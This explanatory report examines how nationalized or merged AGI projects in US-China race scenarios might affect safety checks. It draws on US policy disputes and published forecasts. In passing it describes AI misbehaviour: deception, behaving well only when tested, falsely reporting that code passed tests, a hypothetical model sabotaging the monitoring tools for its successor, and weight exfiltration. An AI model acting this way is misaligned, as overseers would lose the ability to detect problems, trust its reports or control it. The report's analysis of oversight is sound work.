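# Government-run and merged AGI projects in AI race scenarios, and what they do to safety checks

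## What a government-run or merged AGI project is, and what safety diligence means

A government-run AGI project is an attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a state makes the main decisions or can block them. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all mental work. Private companies, mostly American, now lead the field, and their main rivals are Chinese companies. In several published scenarios of this competition, a government eventually steps in. It may start its own project, push companies to merge, or share control of the leading company through a joint committee, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. This would change who owns and controls the most capable systems. It might also change how hard the project looks for evidence that those systems are going wrong, and how it responds to any it finds.

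### Misalignment and warning signs

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly while appearing obedient. This can happen because developers train a modern model rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. The score measures behaviour, so a model that does good work in all circumstances can earn the same score as one that does good work only when it is being tested. Developers cannot tell from the score alone which one they have.

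Inspecting a model's weights would settle the matter if anyone could reliably read its aims from them. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field has little or no understanding of how its systems work inside, and they treat loss of human control as the default result of building AI far beyond human ability. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to such development. Many researchers are less pessimistic, though opinions vary widely. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites the AI company Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

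So developers mostly have to work with warning signs, meaning evidence short of proof that a system is misaligned. Hastings-Woodhouse's examples include deception and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. These signs are ambiguous. If a model reports that its code passed a test it never ran, it may be hiding something, it may have picked up a bad habit in training, or the testing software may have a bug. To find out which, researchers have to repeat the test under varied conditions and perhaps retrain the model, which takes time.

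A project's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, and a larger lead makes it easier to stop and investigate a warning sign. Suppose a proper investigation would halt work for four months. A developer with a one-year lead would still be eight months ahead afterwards, while a developer with a two-month lead would be two months behind, even though the evidence and the danger are the same. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging AGI projects, argues more generally that a larger lead weakens the incentive to race. It also argues that racing makes it harder to invest in safety at all, and harder to pause between human-level and superhuman AI, when safety work would be most valuable.

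Two other things push a developer to carry on. First, the developer itself would lose out by falling behind, whereas a misaligned system would harm everybody. Second, even conscientious people can come to believe that stopping would make disaster more likely by letting a more careless rival win. This reasoning assumes that the careful developer's system is safer, but the warning sign is evidence against that. It also assumes that the rival would not stop on seeing the same evidence, which the developer may never have tried to find out.

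### Who commands, and how many projects there are

People use "nationalization" for several arrangements. Strictly, it means that the state takes ownership or full command of AI developers. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) called this total nationalization and thought it unlikely in the United States, largely for practical reasons. Several of the companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI laboratories were tightly integrated with the rest of the business. They expected soft nationalization instead, in which the state gains control through contracts, orders and conditions while the companies stay private. They sorted the possible measures into thirteen groups. A mild measure only requires a company to report its large training runs. Stronger ones give officials board seats with votes on key issues, or have a joint public-private committee manage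 the laboratory.

Ownership is a weak indicator of control, because a company can keep its shareholders, offices and name and still need an official's consent for every important decision. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and argues that the contest is over authority, especially over who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

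Consolidation means combining several developers, or their computing power, into one project, whoever owns it. It differs from nationalization, which changes who commands a project, and either can happen without the other.

| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide | Rival private laboratories | A private merger |
| A government decides or can block | Separate laboratories under state command | A single state project |

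Two companies could merge and pool their data centres under one private board without giving the government any more say than it had before. A state can also direct several laboratories that continue to compete with each other. China is the nearest existing case of this. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing steers its AI companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has good reason not to absorb them because a takeover might destroy the talent and competition it needs. In what follows, "state project" covers both cells in the bottom row of the table.

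Some factors make the two changes more likely to happen together. Forethought points out that a government's attention is limited (there is only one president), so fewer projects probably means closer ties between each project and the state. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might legally get a single project without buying any companies. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, it could control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. Whether the law permits this is contested.

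The distinction matters because the effects people predict from "nationalization" have different causes. Domestic racing would ease mainly because fewer projects were competing, and a private merger might achieve that too. Classification and security clearances would come from state command, and they could apply to five laboratories as easily as to one. Arguments about a "Manhattan Project for AI" tend to assume both changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which one is supposed to produce the predicted effects.

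### The four steps of safety diligence

Safety diligence is the effort a project puts into finding warning signs, reporting them, and stopping or changing course in response. It has four steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a project uses its newest model to write software, including the tools that will monitor the next model. The model's code is excellent, except that the monitoring tools contain three times as many errors as anything else it writes.

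Researchers can find the pattern only by comparing error rates between kinds of task, and a rushed project may never make that comparison. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state project to test and report at regular intervals, after every set increase in the computing power behind a model, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. She wants this to begin early in development, because a model could be stolen, be misused or get out of control before any customer uses it.

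The researcher who finds the pattern must then report it to people with the power to respond. Technical staff will usually know of a danger before the leadership does. But a manager with a deadline may hold up the report, clearance rules may limit who can hear it, or the researcher may reasonably fear looking foolish if the cause turns out to be a bug.

Next, someone independent has to judge whether the reported errors are sabotage or reflect a shortage of good monitoring code in the training data. The head of the team that wants to launch the model next week knows a great deal about it but is badly placed to decide, because one of the possible answers would stop the launch. An independent judge loses nothing by giving the unwelcome answer. The judge must also be competent enough to follow the evidence, or they will end up deferring to the team under examination. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes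 a board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project, along with a team that estimates risks and is separate from the people who manage those risks.

Last, the project has to act on the judgement. It might pause, retrain the model, or stop using it for monitoring. Carrying on can also be defensible if the judge finds an innocent explanation. The main concern is that everyone will accept that the sign is serious but nobody will change the schedule.

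Each step depends on the one before it, so a weakness in any of them undermines the rest. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, a real warning sign would lead to a proper response only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Making one step perfect would raise that to about 51 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and assuming independence is generous, because staff who see the leadership ignore one report will write fewer and may eventually stop looking for warning signs. Later sections cover the effect of state control on each step separately, since it could easily strengthen one and weaken another.

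### Safety and security

Security here means protecting model weights, methods and data centres from theft and sabotage, while safety concerns what the system itself does. Discussions of state projects often confuse the two, concluding that a state project would be safe because governments know a lot about protecting secrets.

A data centre with perfect security could still contain a misaligned model. Even if no spy, employee or foreign service ever stole anything, the project might trust the model with more and more work, including research on its own successor, while the model pursued aims that nobody there intended. The security measures would not help the staff detect the problem.

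Barnett and Scher rate the risk that outsiders misuse advanced AI as low under a US national project, in which the government races to build the technology and to control its development worldwide, and as high if today's light regulation continues. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both futures. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, made by two analysts who dislike both options, but the pattern is what one would expect if a state takeover mostly improved security.

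Some measures serve both security and safety. Controls that stop a thief from copying the weights may also stop a model from sending out a copy of itself. A project that prevents theft also keeps more of its lead, which it could use for safety checks or to go faster.

### Where the idea came from

The usual model for a state AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would organise a similar project for AI. Cheng and Katzke, writing partly in reply, objected that an industry with more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants has little in common with nuclear research in the 1940s.

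The comparison reached official policy advice on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners approved the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission set a very high bar for AGI, defining it as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two specific actions it proposed were more modest than the program's name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation contains nothing about state ownership, and neither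 action involves checking the systems for misalignment. In the terms used above, it describes a well-funded form of soft nationalization with an explicit instruction to race.

In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray, but she grants them the one merit of drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether presidents or company heads.

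An American government programme can now have "Super Intelligence" in its title without having anything to do with superhuman AI. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new term is "Super Intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October coordinates federal work on AI and is not a Manhattan Project for AGI. Nor is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects. Agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

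If a government set up such a project, or took command of the companies already at work, the claimed gains for safety diligence are less racing and better security, which together should give the project more time to act on a warning sign. The claimed harms are less outside scrutiny and less internal dissent. Forethought notes that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and secrecy could shut out many of those who remained, while employees under secrecy rules might find it harder to raise an alarm. These harms would mainly affect the earlier steps, where people find a warning sign, report it and have it judged. The overall effect would depend on whether the gains are real and would survive a race between states, and on whether a government that wanted to avoid the harms could do so.

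## Degrees of state control, and how far the United States has gone

A government can take control of AI development in steps, from informal agreements about testing to outright ownership. These steps change who decides whether to train and release a model and who would learn of a warning sign, both of which matter for safety diligence. The table lists eight arrangements in rough order of control, with the American position in early December 2026.

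| Arrangement | Who decides on training and release | Who would learn of a warning sign | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | The company | The company, and government testers if they find it or the company tells them | In use |
| Contract with security terms | The company, though an agency sets terms for what it buys | The company, and the agency if the contract requires reports | In use, and the source of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
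| Compelled priority or disclosure | The company, after it serves the state first or files reports | Also the officials who receive the reports, if they asked the right questions | Reporting rule of 2023 revoked in 2025; threat of compulsion in February 2026 |
| Required approval before release | The company decides on training; an agency can block release | The agency, usually late in development | Not law, though one analyst sees licensing in practice |
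| Government seats in management | Company managers and officials together | Those officials, if managers pass the news up | No known case at a leading developer |
| Requisition of computing power | The state, by choosing who gets the chips | The chosen project and its overseers | Not tried |
| Forced merger | The merged project's leaders, on the state's terms | One organisation instead of several | Not tried |
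| Ownership | Officials, or managers they appoint | The state's own chain of command | Preliminary talks about shares |

The invented example of a model that writes excellent code, except when it works on the tools that will monitor its successor, shows how much the third column matters. Government testers working under a voluntary agreement would probably miss the pattern, because they would have a nearly finished model for a few weeks and the evidence would be in months of the company's internal work. A compulsory report would reveal it only if the company had compared the error rates and was required to report them. An official on a management committee could ask for the figures at any time, but would first need a reason to suspect something.

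A private company's work becomes a state project roughly when the company needs government approval to release a model, because the government can then block one of its main decisions. Approval at release still comes late, since the company may already have used the model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one. In their 2024 list of measures, Cheng and Katzke treat approval of large training runs as a separate power, which would involve officials much earlier.

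The order is only approximate, because ownership does not always bring control. Governments can also combine arrangements or skip some of them.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

In American discussions, the usual legal route to the stronger forms of control is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. Three of its titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III uses loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things needed for national defense. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

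Title VII also allows the government to gather information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. They had to disclose the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government never required any particular test or told companies which capabilities to report, so a developer that had not looked for a warning sign had nothing to disclose.

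Title I is much stronger. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers within it. The first lets the government have its orders filled ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells, and agencies use it regularly. The second lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Presidents used this second power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War.

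The allocation power is the one that could end rival training without changing who owns any company, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggested. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips running together, often for months. The president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military could not get enough of them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could then order suppliers to serve the chosen project first, and forbid anyone to use the remaining chips for training runs above a certain size. One ending of *AI 2027* includes a merger that relies on the act.

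This plan would be simplest to apply to companies that rent their computing power. Some developers own their data centres, and an order redirecting those would look much more like a seizure, even though the statute mentions "facilities".

It is uncertain whether courts would accept any of this. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. Judges are also suspicious when the executive finds sweeping authority in ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. An order deciding which companies may develop advanced AI would invite the same objection. In the government's favor, Congress openly wrote the DPA to direct parts of the economy. Suppliers also already sell computing power, so the government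 would avoid the harder question of whether it can make a company produce something new.

Congress must also renew the act regularly. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the funding law in early September, and it also runs to 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers were still in use on 8 October, when the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

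A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act by five years and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let a president use the title's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies.

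### The steel seizure case

The main precedent on presidential seizure, like the DPA, dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, with a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills at first. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them, now on behalf of the United States.

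The companies sued, and eight weeks after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The majority held that the president's own constitutional powers did not authorise the seizure either, even in wartime.

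Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. If a president took over an AI company just by declaring that national security required it, the case would closely resemble Truman's. If he instead issued an order allocating computing power under Title I of the DPA, he would claim to be acting with Congress's authority, and the lawsuit would depend on whether the DPA authorizes such an order.

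The DPA's history gives some support to a narrow reading. In 1952 the act had another title, which allowed the government to requisition property under set conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met those conditions and called the procedure too slow for the crisis. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the remaining titles were never a substitute for it.

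A ruling like Youngstown might also be a less effective remedy for AI than it was for steel. The mills went back to their owners almost unchanged. But if officials had spent eight weeks pooling several laboratories' methods and model weights, the staff would still know what they had learned even after a court ordered the companies separated.

### Why control might build up lever by lever

These legal difficulties are part of the reason Cheng and Katzke expect soft nationalization rather than a single government-led project. They also think policymakers, after decades of favouring private industry, would fear that removing competition could lose the American lead. Their most important argument is that the government can usually get what it wants without a takeover. For example, it can impose security rules if it fears theft, or limit who companies can sell to if it fears foreign use. They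 expect officials to adopt such measures one at a time, as new threats appear, and to keep full nationalization as a last resort.

They illustrate this with three invented futures. In one, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons in 2029. The US government responds with security clearances for researchers, limits on sharing research, permits for advanced chips and seats on company boards, but the AI companies remain private. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme case, set in 2035. That company is a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design biological weapons.

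The argument is persuasive for a moderately worried government but weaker for one that believes a rival is months from superhuman AI, because cost and political resistance would then matter much less. Cheng and Katzke accept that full nationalization is possible in the right circumstances, and their precedents include the government's majority stake in General Motors in 2009, which would have seemed far-fetched a few years earlier.

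If the government does take control one measure at a time, nobody may design the overall system with careful safety checks in mind. A government could restrict customers, vet employees and guard data centres without gaining a new way to learn of warning signs. Some of the measures on Cheng and Katzke's list would help, such as placing permanent officials inside laboratories, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But a government worried mainly about China would have less reason to choose those first.

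### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest the United States has come to compelling a leading AI developer began as a contract dispute with Anthropic. The company let the Pentagon use its Claude models but prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that language, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

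Officials at the meeting threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the DPA to get its software without its agreement, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Hegseth was turning the DPA against American companies, in a statement covered by Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

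The legal strength of a DPA order would have depended on what it demanded. Rozenshtein thinks both sides would have had respectable arguments if the government had demanded the same model without the contractual limits, with the act's broad wording slightly favouring the government. An order to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model looks more like a demand for a new product, and it might also raise free-speech objections.

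The power to order retraining would affect safety checks far more than the power to change a contract. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, so the developer would have to repeat many of its checks. An official who could order retraining and set the deadline would effectively decide how much time the developer had for them.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk instead of using the Defense Production Act, and in early March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under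 a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

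None of this gave the Pentagon a say over how Anthropic trains Claude or when it releases new versions to other customers. The dispute therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale, though it included a threat to go further. That threat may have had an effect even without an order. Rozenshtein notes that other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that legal uncertainty can itself help officials who want a company to give way.

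The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from acting on a warning sign in a model that the military already uses, when the model may need to be restricted or retrained. The judges were considering limits on use, and a court might well treat a genuine safety repair differently. But a contractor that had watched Anthropic lose its Pentagon business might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model had to be withdrawn.

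### The turn toward review before release

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, other officials wanted more access to it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* traces this to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By spring 2026, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

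Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, would examine. The White House abruptly postponed a draft executive order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June.

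Under the order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Officials also plan to measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The order does not require licensing or approval. Officials had reportedly considered stronger rules and narrowed them before adoption, according to the CADE Project's *US executive order links AI innovation with cybersecurity and national security goals*.

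The administration completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had seen it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with other governments.

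Conner's description is plausible even though companies can legally refuse, because a developer that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid Anthropic's experience, has good reasons to wait for the reviewers. Platformer reports a different worry among critics, who fear the administration could use approval to block models it considers "woke" or to extract favours. If companies saw the review as political, they would have a reason to show the testers as little as possible.

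The arrangement has clear limits as a way of catching misalignment. Thirty days may be enough to measure whether a model can break into a computer network, but it is very little time to establish whether a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. The known parts of the policy concentrate on cybersecurity, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether it covers deception or sabotage.

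### The public argument over nationalization

Mythos also revived public discussion of nationalization. The Atlantic took up the subject in April 2026, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in the news outlet Zeteo in October. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

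Advocates of public control tend to argue that a technology that could endanger the public, displace workers or concentrate great wealth should not be left to a few private companies. Public ownership would give voters at least an indirect say and a share of the profits. But a government that earned money from every successful model would have a new reason to approve the next release, so a large shareholding might make it a less independent judge of warning signs.

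Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all of these proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His objection extends to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization, using the phrase more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do. He argues that industries discover which ideas work through competition, and that the field would stagnate if officials part-owned the companies, because they would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees dangers to free speech and national competitiveness, and would prefer taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

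His case is strongest on innovation, since several competing laboratories may find more ways to detect misalignment than one state project would. But competition also gives each laboratory a reason to cut its checks short, and he has a weaker answer to that problem. His argument is also compatible with some forms of state control, such as a general rule requiring safety tests before release.

OpenAI proposed such a rule on the day Trump signed his order. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that elected governments should set the rules, and calls for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release once the agency has enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release without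 penalty.

The plan would go further than the present voluntary system. Independent assessors would periodically examine models that companies use internally, where some of the most important warning signs may first appear. The law would protect employees who report serious risks to regulators. Congress would also override state laws covering the same dangers, so companies would have a single set of rules and more would depend on how well the federal agency worked. Officials would be more likely to learn of a warning sign, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

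## Who is racing in the published scenarios: companies, governments or both

Under OpenAI's plan, the company deciding whether to release a model would still have close rivals in both the United States and China. American developers compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers. The American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic power, and each fears what the other would do with a more capable system. The leading American company is in both races, and a merger of American companies could end only the race among themselves.

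Suppose a developer needs four months to investigate a warning sign. Its nearest American rival is one month behind, and the best Chinese company is six months behind. If the developer stops work to investigate, the American rival overtakes it after a month. If the two American companies had already merged, they could have finished the investigation and still been two months ahead of China. But if the Chinese company were also only a month behind, or could steal the model and catch up overnight, the merger would have helped little.

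People who write about the future of AI disagree about which race drives the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence", meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like program in 2024 was thinking mainly of a race with China.

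### Aschenbrenner's Project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought outright nationalization was possible but expected the leading laboratories to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon might then deal with this venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would be both merged and under state command, possibly with private shareholders still in place.

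Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares the likely path to a government AGI project with the US response to Covid in the spring of 2020. Officials played down the virus at first, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had found trillions of dollars. The essay predicts that officials would similarly ignore superintelligence until something frightened them, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The government would then act late and clumsily, but on a huge scale.

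Aschenbrenner thought the American government would have to act because no startup can handle superintelligence. He also did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world. He argued that democratic governments already control armies, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries. The special governance arrangements of AI laboratories, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts. Even the vice president had not known about the original Manhattan Project, so as checks on the new project he suggested that Congress take part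 and that the Senate confirm the senior officials.

He also thought that a private company could not keep out Chinese intelligence, and that the United States would have no lead without protection for the model weights.

He argued that commercial competition could push all the laboratories to rush through the period when AI begins to automate AI research. They might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, but no laboratory could do so unless the others agreed. He doubted that regulation could keep up with events that changed every week. A merger would solve this coordination problem because the laboratories would no longer be rivals.

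But Aschenbrenner's own example of a hard decision involves the race between states. The project's leaders have ambiguous alignment measurements and some warning signs about the next model, and a three-month delay would give them more confidence. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not explain what they should do. He says he is not confident a government project would handle such a situation well, but argues that startups would probably do worse.

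The leaders in this example have a clear chain of command and no domestic competitors, but they still might not dare to stop for three months. A chain of command settles who decides, but it does not make leaders more willing to delay a project that is partly meant to beat China. How much Aschenbrenner's plan helps safety diligence therefore depends on whether the lead over China is long and secure, and whether leaders are willing to give up some of it.

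### How the forecast stands in late 2026

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares his forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on track, but the political ones had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no president had used the Defense Production Act to create a project. Aschenbrenner had expected tighter export controls, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25 per cent tariff. The closest match to his political forecasts was the growth in defence contracts, including one worth $200 million for Anthropic.

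Another review, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, lists the government project as "Open". This seems fair, because Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and December 2026 is near the start of that window.

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to be a major trigger for alarm in Washington, and it may already have happened. Stephen Witt, in a New Yorker passage quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), counts Chinese spying on AI companies among the forecasts that have come true. The spying has not led to a government project. This is only a partial test, since spies can target a company without getting very far, and Aschenbrenner had in mind a scandal that would give every senator a strong opinion.

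Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to start a couple of years before AI began improving itself rapidly, so that it had time to secure the laboratories and build a merged organisation that worked. He now expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to a letter to investors in his fund reported by Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. If he is right, much of that preparation time has gone. A project founded in 2027 would have to combine rival teams, move them to secure sites and agree on safety checks while the models were improving fastest.

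### Tabarrok's objection

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises, including that AGI is coming and will be essential in war, but denies that a government takeover must follow. He points out that the same premises fit electricity. It spread fast, gave great power to those who had it, and is used in every tank and missile factory, yet private companies and individuals did most of the work of developing it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are similar. Governments buy these things and protect their military advantage by keeping the last few steps of production secret. For example, a rival that knows how to generate electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers.

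Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversaw so much of the supply chain. Tabarrok expected AGI to be less like a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it exists, and more like an industrial input that needs a lot of further work before it has a military use. In 2024, GPT-4 solved only about 2 per cent of the tasks in a test of real software work, while Devin, a product that added tools and procedures to a model, solved between 14 and 23 per cent. An army could similarly buy a commercial model, add its own tools and data, and keep only those additions secret.

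A reader who replied beneath Tabarrok's essay found a weakness in this. The additions are cheap, and the reader's own startup had built good ones in a few months with a few engineers. The trained model is expensive, and a thief can steal it by copying a file, which isn't possible with a steel industry. A government would therefore have a reason to guard the model, although it could do so without running the company.

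Technical progress since 2024 has strengthened the reader's reply, because models now do much more with less help. Kokotajlo says AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies. Political developments have so far supported Tabarrok's view, since the US government has mostly acted as a customer and a tester.

Public calls for nationalization are weak evidence that it is coming. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces demands for sweeping political control, usually in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) is one such demand. Ackerman starts from nearly the same premise as Aschenbrenner, that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, but he worries about the oligarchs who own it.

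If Tabarrok is right, the race between companies continues to affect safety checks. Misalignment would also begin in the training of the general model, but his solution protects a different part of the system. He would leave the general model in private hands, and the armed forces would then build their secret tools on top of it. One advantage of his arrangement is that thousands of civilian customers would be using the same model and might notice if something was wrong with it.

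### Why Barnett and Scher think a national project would still be dangerous

Barnett and Scher agree with Aschenbrenner that the US government is likely to join the race, but they think joining would be a terrible mistake. In their US National Project scenario, officials first help companies with security and restrict exports. Later they take increasing control of development, perhaps by merging the companies or backing one of them. The project tries to build superintelligence first, probably by using AI to automate AI research, and to keep powerful AI away from China and terrorists. The United States would then use its military or economic advantage to stop other countries' projects.

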